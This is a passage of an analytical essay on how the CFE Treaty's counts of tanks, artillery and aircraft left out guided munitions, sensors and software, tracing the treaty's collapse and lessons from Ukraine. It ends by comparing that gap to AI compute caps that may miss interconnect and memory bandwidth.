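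To check an index, the other parties would have needed to know how thick a tank's armour was, what its gun could penetrate and how accurately it fired. Those facts would have been especially useful to an enemy designing a new warhead. The Congressional Budget Office had to use scores from 1979 because the Pentagon's later assessments were classified or used other methods. The Pentagon would have been very unlikely to give Soviet inspectors newer figures that Congress's own analysts could not publish.

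Without such data, a government could have appeared to comply by declaring an old version of a tank while quietly installing better fire control. If each of 20,000 tanks improved by 11 per cent, the difference between the M60A1 and the M60A3, the army would gain the equivalent of 2,200 tanks.

Even accurate scores would have left out most of what worried Soviet officers. The division's score has no line for radars, command posts or data links. To estimate the effect of Follow-on Forces Attack, the Congressional Budget Office had to use a different kind of model, which simulated how the fighting would develop. The office found that attacking Pact reinforcements could be worth as much to NATO as five extra armoured divisions and would reduce the Pact's advantage by 11 per cent after 60 days. Spending about the same amount, some $50 billion, on better tanks, fighting vehicles, helicopters and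 rocket launchers would reduce it by only 2 per cent.

The office warned that the deep-attack weapons might work much less well than planned, or not at all. Negotiators would have had to decide whether to count five divisions against NATO's ceilings even though NATO might never get them.

### Munition stocks

A ceiling on guided munitions would have come closer to limiting the source of the gain. The parties would have declared how many guided rockets, shells, bombs and missiles they had, and inspectors would have counted them in depots. Jaruzelski made a similar proposal in 1987, when he called for cuts in the most powerful and precise weapons.

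One proposal from the period shows how easily munitions could replace troops, which governments were trying to limit. At a workshop for GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), a participant suggested bringing home a third to a half of American troops in Europe and spending the savings on munitions. The annual cost of one American service member there would buy ten rockets for the Multiple Launch Rocket System. Cutting 1,000 troops would therefore have paid for 10,000 rockets a year without adding a launcher.

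A party could have evaded a limit on stocks by hiding rounds in ordinary buildings, keeping them outside the treaty area until a crisis, or storing guidance kits separately from unguided bombs and assembling them later. Inspectors would have needed to follow munitions from factory to depot, but Koulik and Kokoski (1991) note in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* that the treaty did not provide for continuous monitoring of production or storage sites.

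Such a ceiling would also have limited weapons that defenders needed. Advocates of *non-offensive defence* wanted armies that could protect their own territory but not invade anyone else's. Many of their plans replaced tanks with dispersed infantry and guided antitank weapons, so a general limit on guided munitions made little sense for them.

### Missile range and deep-strike aircraft

A limit on range fits non-offensive defence better. It would have allowed missiles that could stop tanks near the border but banned those that could hit airfields and railways far behind it. A related idea in West Germany was "structural inability to attack". A collection by Bertram, Lamers and colleagues (1988) included a systematic comparison of several versions.

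Range limits had a recent precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many weapons NATO wanted for Follow-on Forces Attack had ranges well below 500 kilometres, so the CFE Treaty would have needed a lower threshold to cover them.

An inspector could have estimated range from a missile's size and test flights. But a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a party could have understated its range by testing it with a heavy one. An aircraft could also have carried a short-range missile closer to its target.

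Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator at the earlier Vienna talks, had a simpler plan, described in the newsletter Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989), to cut personnel and six categories of weapons by half over ten years. Five of the categories resemble those in the CFE Treaty, and the sixth was tactical surface-to-surface missiles. Missile launchers are large enough to inspect, so including these missiles was probably the most practical way to extend the treaty. But the plan would have reduced the number of missiles without limiting their accuracy. If a government halved its missiles and made each remaining one ten times as likely to destroy its target, it could expect to destroy five times as many targets as before.

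John Tillson's *Devising an Arms Control Proposal for Tactical Air Forces* applied the idea to aircraft. Because the talks aimed to prevent surprise attacks, he proposed restricting aircraft whose only role was deep attack. Inspectors could identify these aircraft by type, but an air force could replace them with multirole fighters that could also carry out deep attacks. NATO objected on similar grounds when the Pact wanted to exempt interceptors because of their mission.

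In January 1988 an American diplomat suggested that Washington might also have to offer a cut in its strike aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Aiming for Conventional Arms Plan That Soviets Could Accept*. A RAND study proposed that the Soviets cut about seven tanks and artillery pieces for every one that NATO gave up, but American diplomats thought Moscow more likely to accept three or four to one. If specialists differed this much over the exchange rate for tanks and guns, a rate between tanks and missiles would have been even harder to agree on.

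### Zones closed to long-range weapons

Governments had been proposing special zones in Central Europe since the 1950s. Lellouche and Paolini describe the Western Eden Plan of 1955, which included an inspection zone along the line between the two blocs. In 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed banning nuclear weapons from both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia, with ground and air inspections. NATO objected that this would make the Pact's conventional superiority more important. Poland then offered to add conventional cuts to the plan, but the Western powers refused.

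Under a similar plan for conventional weapons, the parties would have kept missile launchers and strike aircraft a certain distance from the border. Inspectors would have needed to check only whether such a weapon was in the zone, not how good it was. If the distance were 100 kilometres, a missile with a range of 150 kilometres could reach 50 kilometres across the border. A later version with a range of 300 kilometres could reach 200 kilometres across without moving the launcher.

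Mobile launchers could also return quickly, and aircraft even faster. Withdrawing equal distances would have hurt NATO more, because West Germany was narrow and the Soviet Union had far more room behind the front. A West German government committee raised this concern about lack of depth in 1967, even though it supported mutual troop cuts.

### Tests

A government is unlikely to rely on a complicated weapon that it has never tested, so a ban on tests could slow development before there were any weapons to count. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned tests of several types of defence against nuclear missiles. Proposals for test limits in the 1980s mostly concerned nuclear and anti-satellite weapons, not conventional guided missiles.

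A ban on flight tests of complete missiles would have stopped the most realistic part of the Assault Breaker programme. But the tests took place in New Mexico, far outside the CFE Treaty's area, and a missile flight of about 100 kilometres over a closed range is much harder to monitor than an intercontinental one. The ban would not have covered the seeker tests on towers and aircraft, which needed no missile launch.

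Even an observed launch could be ambiguous. The United States could have described an early flight of the Patriot-based Assault Breaker missile as an air-defence test. Engineers could also have improved the data links during ordinary military exercises.

### Notification without limits

Governments could have agreed to report new capabilities without limiting them. European states did some of this in the Vienna Document of November 1990, a separate agreement on confidence-building. They agreed to exchange information each year about their forces, military budgets and plans to deploy major weapons, and to give notice of certain military activities and let others observe them.

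A state could have reported its guided missiles and radar aircraft in the same way. Other governments would have had time to respond, and inspectors could have compared the reports with what they saw at bases. But a government could have reported accurately every year and still bought as many as it liked. It could also have reported a modernised launcher without saying what its missiles could do.

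American and Soviet analysts who discussed Dean's plan also discussed a proposal by the American researcher Randall Forsberg on the data governments would need to negotiate and verify large cuts. Better data might have helped the negotiators decide what to limit next. Soviet officers would have gained less, because they already followed American programmes closely in published sources. They wanted to stop NATO from deploying these weapons, and an annual report would not have done that.

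### What an inspector could see

The treaty's inspection system was suited to checking platforms. It designated military units and storage sites as "objects of verification", and states with more of these had to accept more inspections. In the first 120 days after the treaty took effect, each state had to accept a number of inspections equal to 20 per cent of its objects. Inspectors came in teams of up to nine. They could bring tape measures, cameras, binoculars, torches and laptop computers, but their hosts could refuse most other equipment.

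These tools are good enough for checking a tank regiment, because its vehicles are large, take a long time to build in quantity, and need crews, workshops and training grounds. If a unit declares 90 tanks, an inspector can visit its base and count them. The table shows how much harder the other sources of strength would have been to check.

| What to count | Where it is | What an inspector could learn | Main way to evade a limit |
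|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Mostly at known units and storage sites | Type, number and external dimensions | Hide complete units or keep them outside the area |
| Munitions | Depots, or any secure building | Number of rounds in the places visited | Store them elsewhere or add guidance later |
| Sensors | Bases, aircraft, vehicles and civilian facilities | The presence of an antenna or camera, but not always its performance | Give military work to civilian equipment or improve its electronics |
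| Software | Computers in command posts and weapons | Almost nothing from outside | Install a new version after the inspection |

Software is the hardest of these to limit. An inspector could open a command truck and find the same computers as the year before, even though a new program sent targets to the launchers in one minute instead of ten. Detecting the change would require access to the program or a test of the whole network, and either could show an enemy how to jam the network. The owner could also change the program again the day after the inspection.

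Inspectors could have counted large radar aircraft with little trouble, but smaller radars, cameras and receivers are easier to hide and often have civilian uses.

A party would also have had to hide far more tanks than missiles for the cheating to matter. A war in Europe would probably have needed 50 to 100 divisions, so a secret force of a few dozen tanks would have changed little. A dangerous violation would have involved thousands of vehicles organised into units, which satellites and inspectors had a good chance of finding. GAO's estimate for Assault Breaker included 500 air-launched missiles, which a government could hide in a few warehouses.

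Soviet secrecy was no longer the main obstacle by March 1989, when Shevardnadze said Moscow would consider any verification measure on a reciprocal basis. The last stage of his three-stage plan for the talks would have given armies "a strictly defensive character" and set ceilings on "all other categories of arms", which could have included guided weapons. Even with Soviet cooperation, inspectors would have struggled to count munitions and software, and NATO had its own secrets to protect.

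### The case for a crude count

The treaty could make an invasion harder without measuring every kind of strength. An invader attacking a defended front needs large numbers of armoured vehicles and guns, however good its missiles are. Representative Charles Bennett argued at the GAO workshop that only ground forces could occupy territory and win a war. He also acknowledged that tanks with different capabilities were hard to compare.

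An October 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times used similar reasoning to propose limiting a short list of weapons. It argued that limiting tanks alone would not be enough, because infantry could still break through if artillery opened gaps in NATO's defences. But it opposed adding many more categories, on the grounds that other weapons had less offensive capacity and would make an agreement more complicated and harder to verify.

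Even a crude count has to use the right unit. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* criticised the earlier Vienna talks for counting troops because, it said, inspectors could not verify troop numbers and troops mattered less to stability than tanks or aircraft. The platforms counted by the CFE Treaty were easier to verify and mattered more to stability.

Quality scores give some support to ceilings that ignored quality. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (1990) scored the forces each side would have under NATO's proposed ceilings, which were close to the final ones for ground weapons. Before any cuts, the Pact's ground forces in Central Europe were 20 to 90 per cent stronger than NATO's, depending on how long both sides had been mobilising. Under the ceilings, the two would be about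 equal. The office concluded that this should sharply reduce the risk of a successful Pact invasion.

The result was less even in the air, where NATO would be about 32 per cent stronger. The office also warned that its scores were partly subjective and left out training, supplies and communications. Equal scores on the ground therefore did not prove that the armies would be equally strong in battle.

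Many experts thought an attacker needed three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Estimates of the advantage needed across the whole front ranged from about 1.2 to 1 up to 2 to 1. Equal ceilings kept a would-be invader below all of these ratios, at least as long as neither side used weapons that the treaty didn't count. If long-range missiles destroyed 40 per cent of the defender's ground forces before the armies met, an attacker that started with equal forces would outnumber the defender by about 1.7 to 1. Without exceeding any ceiling, the attacker would have an advantage that some of those experts considered enough for an invasion.

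## What became of the omission after 1990?

The parties rewrote the CFE Treaty only once and added no new categories. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) repeats the list of battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters, and its preamble names the January 1989 mandate as a guide. Under the adapted treaty, an artillery battalion that replaced its unguided rockets with guided ones would still have had nothing new to declare.

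### The adapted treaty

Governments wanted a new text because of changes in the alliances, not in weapons. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were joining NATO, but the treaty still counted their tanks in the eastern group. Boese pointed out in *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* that these new NATO members had to coordinate changes in their weapons levels with Russia to stay within the old Warsaw Pact ceiling.

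Thirty states signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It replaced the two group ceilings with a ceiling for each country, and the nested zones with territorial ceilings. The territorial ceilings capped all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery inside a country's borders, whether they belonged to that country or to an ally. A state could station such weapons abroad only with the host's explicit consent or under a United Nations resolution.

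Russia's working paper for the adaptation talks also focused on platforms. According to Walkling's *Russian Proposal for CFE Adaptation Seeks New Limits on NATO Arms*, Russia sought national limits on heavy weapons, tighter constraints on NATO and more freedom to station its own forces where it liked.

The talks came closest to the omitted capabilities when they turned to air power. NATO had just dropped thousands of guided bombs in its air war over Yugoslavia, and Russia wanted tighter restrictions on the alliance's aircraft. It proposed territorial limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which would not have covered the bombs themselves. NATO refused, arguing that nobody could verify limits on weapons that move so easily. Russia got quarterly reports on the number of aircraft instead.

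The adapted treaty never entered into force. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine approved it, but NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. The 1990 ceilings therefore remained the only binding ones.

### The suspension of 2007

Russia called an emergency conference of the parties in June 2007 and presented six "extraordinary circumstances" that it said threatened its security. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, lists them:

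- Six former Pact states had joined NATO but refused to change their group under the treaty.
- Because of this enlargement, NATO's members together exceeded their group's ceilings.
- The United States planned to station conventional weapons in Bulgaria and Romania.
- NATO's members had not ratified the adapted treaty.
- The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not lowered their territorial ceilings as promised.
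- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO but remained outside the treaty.

None of the six is about guided weapons, sensors or command networks. Four are about enlargement or American deployments, and the other two are about promises from Istanbul that NATO states had not kept.

Russian officials often called the treaty outdated, by which they meant that the political map had changed. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007) describes it as "hopelessly outdated" because the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. President Vladimir Putin gave the same reason later that month, according to RFE/RL (2007).

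The Russian General Staff objected most to the *flank limits*, which restricted equipment in the north and south of the treaty area. Only Russia and Ukraine had such limits on where they could put their weapons within their own territory. Putin later said he had asked President George W. Bush how he would like a similar restriction on moving troops from California to Texas. The chief of the General Staff, Yuri Baluyevskiy, also complained about the 46 inspections that NATO states carried out in Russia each year.

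Moscow was also angry about American plans to put missile defences, which the treaty did not limit, in Poland and the Czech Republic. Wilcox suggests that Russia may have hoped to use the treaty to divide NATO over those plans. But missile defences were not among the six circumstances, and they differ from the deep-strike weapons that had worried Ogarkov.

The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia stopped hosting inspections and sending detailed data, although it provided a one-page summary of its holdings until 2010. NATO members stopped sending their data to Russia in November 2011, after talks on reviving the treaty had failed over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015.

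### Complaints about precision weapons

After the suspension, Russian officials and former officials began to mention the omitted weapons. In January 2008 Russia's ambassador to NATO suggested that a new treaty should include navies. By 2013 Yevgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired general who had handled treaties at the defence ministry, wanted a "radical revision" that would also cover drones and carrier-based aircraft. Wilcox notes that NATO had the advantage in these systems. Buzhinskiy was working for a think tank by then, so his proposal was not the government's.

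Anatoly Antonov, who became deputy defence minister in 2011, spoke for the Russian government when he told a NATO–Russia meeting that existing agreements no longer matched the effectiveness of modern high-precision weapons. According to DefenceTalk's *Russia calls on NATO to review Cold War methods of arms control*, he said new weapons had practically erased the difference in effectiveness between nuclear and conventional arms. Ogarkov had made nearly the same claim in 1984. Antonov added that experts had not agreed on how to evaluate the combat effectiveness of drones.

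These remarks show that the old concern had survived, but Russia did not give it as a reason for leaving the treaty. When Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, it cited three circumstances, which Graef lists in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* as NATO's enlargement, its members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and other actions, including transfers of conventional arms. He takes these transfers to mean weapons for Ukraine. Some of those weapons were guided, but Russia objected to Ukraine receiving them, not to the lack of a ceiling.

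Five months later, a Russian delegate in Vienna described Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's pending admission as "the last straw" (Zhdanova, *On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal from the Treaty*, 2023).

The official reasons probably understate how much precision weapons mattered to Moscow. A government that wants to leave a treaty needs to point to broken promises or changed circumstances, and NATO had never promised to limit its missiles. By 2023 Russia also had many long-range guided weapons of its own and was firing them at Ukraine. But the flank limits, NATO enlargement and the dispute over Georgia and Moldova are enough to explain the treaty's collapse, and a ceiling on guided weapons would not have settled any of them.

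### Proposals to widen the count

The best-known official proposal came from Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, in August 2016. In a text published by the Federal Foreign Office, he called for regional ceilings and minimum distances between forces, especially around the Baltic. He wanted new agreements to cover drones and other new weapons, and to take account of small mobile units and their transport. Inspectors would also need to work quickly in a crisis and in disputed territories.

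Wolfgang Richter, a German arms control specialist, reported that 14 European states supported the initiative but that its military content was still unclear. Washington's first reaction was lukewarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Europeans Seek Conventional Arms Talks*. A Russian deputy foreign minister told TASS that Moscow was studying the idea and wanted to see how other countries responded.

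Heiko Maas, a later German foreign minister, started a separate process in 2018 on new technologies, including drones and hypersonic weapons. The German foreign policy institute DGAP (2019) thought it difficult to combine equipment ceilings with such a variety of new capabilities. Other specialists agreed that the old rules left too much out. Watson (2020) listed the failure to cover new technologies among the weaknesses of European arms control, and the Deep Cuts Commission (2020), a group of arms control experts, was particularly concerned about conventional long-range strike weapons.

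*The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) makes a more concrete proposal, a "mini-CFE" to support a ceasefire in Ukraine. Simonet had worked on the treaty as an adviser to the French delegation in Vienna. His mini-CFE would limit drones as well as the five original categories of weapons within agreed areas, with inspections and data exchanges. His precedent is the Balkans, where the states of the region accepted ceilings on the same five categories after the war in Bosnia and destroyed 6,580 heavy weapons.

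| Proposal | What it would cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buzhinskiy, 2013 | Drones, carrier-based aircraft and navies | Numbers and exchange rates between categories |
| Steinmeier, 2016 | Forces in sensitive regions, mobility and new weapons such as drones | How to measure mobility, and which drones to count |
| Konstantin Kosachyov, 2023 | Drones and other systems that have appeared since 1990 | Which other systems |
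| Simonet, 2025 | The five categories and drones, in agreed areas | Which drones to count, and how many to allow |

Kosachyov, the deputy chairman of Russia's upper house of parliament, made his suggestion as Russia began to leave the treaty, according to Interfax's *CFE Treaty no longer relevant*. It is hard to know how serious he was, because he wanted to build on the agreement Moscow was leaving.

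All four proposals would cover drones, but none defines a unit for counting them. Some drones are as large as light aircraft and return to a runway after each flight, so inspectors could count them much as they counted fighters. Others weigh a few kilograms, cost several hundred dollars and fly once, so counting them would be much like counting shells. Ukraine's factories made more than a million drones in 2024, while the 1990 ceiling on artillery was 20,000 pieces for each group of states.

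### Precision in Ukraine

The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best test of what the treaty's categories missed. It does not test the ceilings themselves, because Russia had suspended the treaty more than 14 years earlier and Ukraine stopped implementing it when the invasion began.

Small drones, which barely existed as weapons in 1990, have caused a large share of the losses. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The estimate came from research with Ukrainian forces, and a drone may finish off a vehicle that a mine or shell has already stopped.

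Drones also shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it. The same institute reported in 2022 that Russian artillery could open fire within about three to five minutes when a drone was watching the target. In 1985 General Vorob'yev had expected Assault Breaker to need six to ten. An ordinary howitzer with a cheap drone had reached the speed that Soviet officers once feared from an expensive American system, although the two figures are not equivalent because the Russian guns were firing at much shorter ranges.

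Guided rockets gave a few launchers in Ukraine far more influence than the CFE Treaty's count of artillery pieces would have shown. In June 2022 the United States began sending HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher whose guided rockets could hit ammunition depots about 80 kilometres away. By late July, when Ukraine had about a dozen of them, an American defence official said they had destroyed more than 100 important targets. This was the supplier's claim, but Russia did move its depots farther back.

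Russia got a similar gain from *glide bombs*. Technicians fit a kit with wings and satellite guidance to an old unguided bomb, which a fighter-bomber can release from tens of kilometres away, often beyond the reach of Ukrainian air defences. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia used more than 3,000 guided bombs in March 2024 alone. The kits turned large stocks of Soviet bombs into guided weapons without adding any aircraft.

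### Numbers in Ukraine

The war has also used up shells, vehicles and soldiers in quantities that European armies had stopped planning for. In the summer of 2022, the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Russia was firing about 20,000 heavy artillery shells a day and Ukraine about 6,000. Under Lanchester's linear law, which suits guns firing into an area, each Ukrainian shell would have had to do 3.3 times as much damage as each Russian shell to match Russia's fire. Russia made slow gains in the Donbas that summer mainly because it fired so many more shells.

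Old tanks mattered too. By the end of 2024, the open-source group Oryx had used photographs and videos to identify more than 3,000 lost Russian tanks. Russia replaced many of them from storage, including some T-62s, a type first built in the 1960s. Some of the storage sites were east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had moved large amounts of equipment before signing the treaty. Russia would have found it much harder to sustain losses on this scale with a smaller stock.

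Russia's shortage of soldiers also had serious effects. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv, and Moscow responded by calling up 300,000 reservists. The CFE Treaty had left out some basic quantities that mattered in Ukraine, including soldiers and shells, as well as advanced technology such as guidance systems. The parties agreed national limits on personnel in a separate document in 1992, but those were only politically binding.

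### Jamming and dispersal

Precision weapons also lost some of their effect as each side adapted. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments, fewer than 10 per cent of American Excalibur guided shells were hitting their targets after Russia learned to jam their satellite signals. Ukraine stopped using them. A fixed treaty score would have been a poor measure of such a weapon, which can lose most of its value in a few months.

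Ukraine lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used in the first months of the war, according to the Royal United Services Institute. Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, failed to reach their targets. At those rates, a unit needed 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that reached its target. Most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy the vehicle.

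Precision therefore depended on large numbers of cheap weapons, whereas Assault Breaker relied on costly missiles. Engineers on both sides have since introduced drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, but the fibre limits their range and can snag or break.

Troops also learned to hide and spread out. Infantry moved in groups of a few soldiers, and commanders stopped massing vehicles where a drone could see them. Vorob'yev had recommended the same responses in the 1980s. They reduced losses but made it very difficult to gather enough force for a breakthrough, as Soviet planners had feared. A weapon can have this effect without hitting anything, because the other side changes its behaviour to avoid it.

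Simonet describes the fighting as closer to the Second World War than to the conflict people expected in the 21st century. The comparison fits the trenches and artillery, but it fits the constant observation from the air much less well. Soviet theorists were right about the value of joining sensors to weapons, but they did not expect cheap civilian electronics to supply so many of the parts, or the result to be a long war of attrition.

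### Did the ceilings redirect investment?

A limit on one kind of weapon can encourage governments to spend more on another, but NATO's holdings suggest that the CFE ceilings did not have this effect. If they had, NATO states that wanted more tanks, guns and aircraft would have reached their limits and put the remaining money into guided weapons. By Boese's figures, NATO's 19 members were entitled to 89,026 limited items before the 1999 adaptation but held only 64,091, so they could have added almost 25,000 without breaking the treaty.

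The United States, which led in most of the omitted technologies, was even further below its limit. In January 1999 it had 3,465 items in the treaty area and was allowed 13,088, nearly four times as many, so the ceiling could hardly have forced it to buy missiles instead.

The dates of the main programmes also count against the idea.

| Programme | Beginning | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | 1960s | Used in Vietnam and in most later American air wars |
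| GPS satellite navigation | 1970s | Guides many later bombs, rockets and drones |
| JSTARS and ATACMS | Late 1970s to 1980s | Entered service; Ukraine first fired ATACMS in 2023 |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for ordinary bombs | Early 1990s | Used over Yugoslavia in 1999 |
| Predator drone | Early 1990s | Flew in 1994 and later carried missiles |
| Guided rockets for existing launchers | 1990s | Widely used in Ukraine |
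| Russian glide-bomb kits | In wide use from 2023 | Fitted to Soviet-era bombs |
| First-person-view attack drones | In wide use from 2023 | Built largely from civilian parts |

The first three programmes predate the ceilings, so they cannot be a response to them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition used JSTARS, ATACMS and laser-guided bombs against Iraq weeks after governments had signed the treaty. The later programmes mostly extended what engineers were already doing, though they could in theory have been a response. Guided rockets are the best candidate because they make each counted launcher more effective, but the United States wanted them when it had plenty of room under its ceiling for more launchers.

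Falling budgets better explain the shift toward guided weapons. American spending on military equipment fell by more than half in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. When there was less money for new aircraft, a kit that made an old bomb accurate was good value. Because the equipment budget was shrinking, guided weapons could take a larger share of it even if spending on them hardly grew.

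In 2003 the United States cancelled one weapon designed for the European military balance, the anti-tank submunition for ATACMS, long after the Soviet divisions it was meant to destroy had left Central Europe. The treaty had helped to remove those divisions, so in this case cuts in the weapons the treaty limited probably reduced the demand for one it did not limit.

Russia is a harder case because the treaty did force deep cuts on the Soviet side. Russia's defence budget collapsed in the 1990s, when its guided arsenal should have grown quickly if Moscow had been putting the savings into it. According to Wilcox, the government adopted a $200 billion rearmament plan in early 2007, when higher oil prices had restored its finances and it was preparing to suspend the treaty. He thinks one motive for the suspension may have been to remove flank limits and inspections that would have hindered the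 plan. The modernisation therefore came mainly as Russia was freeing itself from the ceilings.

Countries that never belonged to the treaty, and so had no CFE ceiling to work around, developed the same kinds of weapons. Israel was a pioneer in military drones, China built a large force of accurate conventional missiles, and Iran designed the Shahed attack drones that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. Like the treaty's members, these countries had better electronics, satellite navigation and enemies to worry about.

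The ceilings most likely did little to cause this development, which was already under way, and failed to stop it. They may have influenced smaller choices, such as upgrading a launcher instead of buying another, especially in countries closer to their limits. Procurement records from the 1990s could show this if officials named the treaty as a reason for choosing munitions over platforms. Graef blames the adapted treaty's failure more on politics than on technology. Governments could not update the rules for new weapons because they could not agree on Russia's place in Europe, and the old rules became less relevant each year.

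## Do AI compute caps overlook interconnect and memory?

Several proposals for international limits on AI would count computing hardware, much as the CFE Treaty counted tanks. A *compute cap* limits the hardware an actor may use for AI, or the amount of calculation it may do. The objection to such caps is that a count of chips, like the treaty's count of tanks, may miss the equipment that makes each one more effective.

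### Chips, training and inference

An *AI chip* is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a *floating-point operation*, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform up to 989 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) when each number takes up 16 bits. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, and FLOP/s measures its speed.

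Developers use these chips for training and inference. *Training* repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Inference* means running the trained model, for example to answer a question.

Chips differ in speed, so many proposals express computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed is two H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later H200 is only one, because it has the same peak speed. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives that speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second.

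A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units always have data to work on. Some of that data comes from the chip's own attached memory, and the rate at which the chip can read it is called *memory bandwidth*. The rest comes from other chips over the *interconnect*, which lets many chips work on one task. If either is too slow, the chip runs below its peak speed.

### Three kinds of cap

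A cap can limit the number of chips held, their combined computing capacity, or the computation that a developer uses. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 100 days, and the chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed. The three kinds of cap would record:

- **Chips held:** 1,000.
- **Computing capacity:** 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- **Computation used:** about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

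Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an early proposal of the third kind in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They wanted one international laboratory to develop advanced AI and everyone else to stop training runs above a set limit, and suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose to limit computation because it depends on physical equipment that is easy to detect, and because every AI method needs it.

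*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them. Four set numerical thresholds: the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table adds approximate conversions to H100-equivalents.

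| Proposal | Training banned above | Capacity banned above | Capacity licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold | No threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | No threshold | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100-equivalents) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100-equivalents) |

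None of these thresholds simply counts chips. A chip count would be the closest equivalent of the CFE Treaty's rule for tanks, and the objection would fully apply to it because it would ignore interconnect and memory. It would also treat an old chip and a new one as equal even if the new one did several times as much arithmetic.

By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, five of the eight proposals include limits on a link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) or latency (how long the data takes to arrive). The count includes any proposal that mentions such a limit, even if the limit isn't part of the cap.

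### Why slow links leave chips idle

In a common form of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. Each group calculates from its examples how every parameter should change. The groups then exchange these results, average them, make the same change to every copy and start the next step. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips within a group hold different parts of it and pass intermediate results to one another many times per step.

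As a simplified example of the effect of slow links, suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and the suggested change to each takes up two bytes. Each group must then send 140 gigabytes (GB) at every step. Suppose also that the calculation takes ten seconds and that the chips cannot calculate while they exchange results.

| Link between groups | Time to exchange results | Share of time spent calculating |
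|---|---|---|
| 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.35 seconds | 97% |
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 78% |
| 25 gigabits per second | 45 seconds | 18% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 1% |

The bandwidth in the first row is roughly what a server with eight H100s can send to other servers. At that speed, the chips do more than five times as much work per day as at 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), but a cap on computing capacity would count them the same in every row. The gap is usually smaller in practice because developers exchange some results while the chips are still calculating.

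If a cap allows a developer to use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, better links let it finish sooner but don't let it perform more operations. The objection about interconnect therefore has little force against the training limits in the proposals. But those limits don't restrict how much a developer runs a model after training it.

### Why memory limits the speed of inference

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token for one user, a chip normally has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, so model size and memory bandwidth set an upper limit on speed.

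Nvidia gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) and the H200's as 4.8 TB/s. For a model of 70 GB, the limits are:

- **H100:** 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens a second
- **H200:** 4,800 ÷ 70 = about 69 tokens a second

The H200 can be 43 per cent faster than the H100, although both count as one H100-equivalent. Arithmetic speed limits neither chip. At one byte per parameter, the model has 70 billion parameters and needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. At 48 tokens a second, the H100 therefore performs about 7 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of its peak.

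Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce a token for every conversation in the batch. It must also store a record of each conversation, so the amount of memory matters as well as its speed. The H100 has 80 GB and the H200 has 141 GB.

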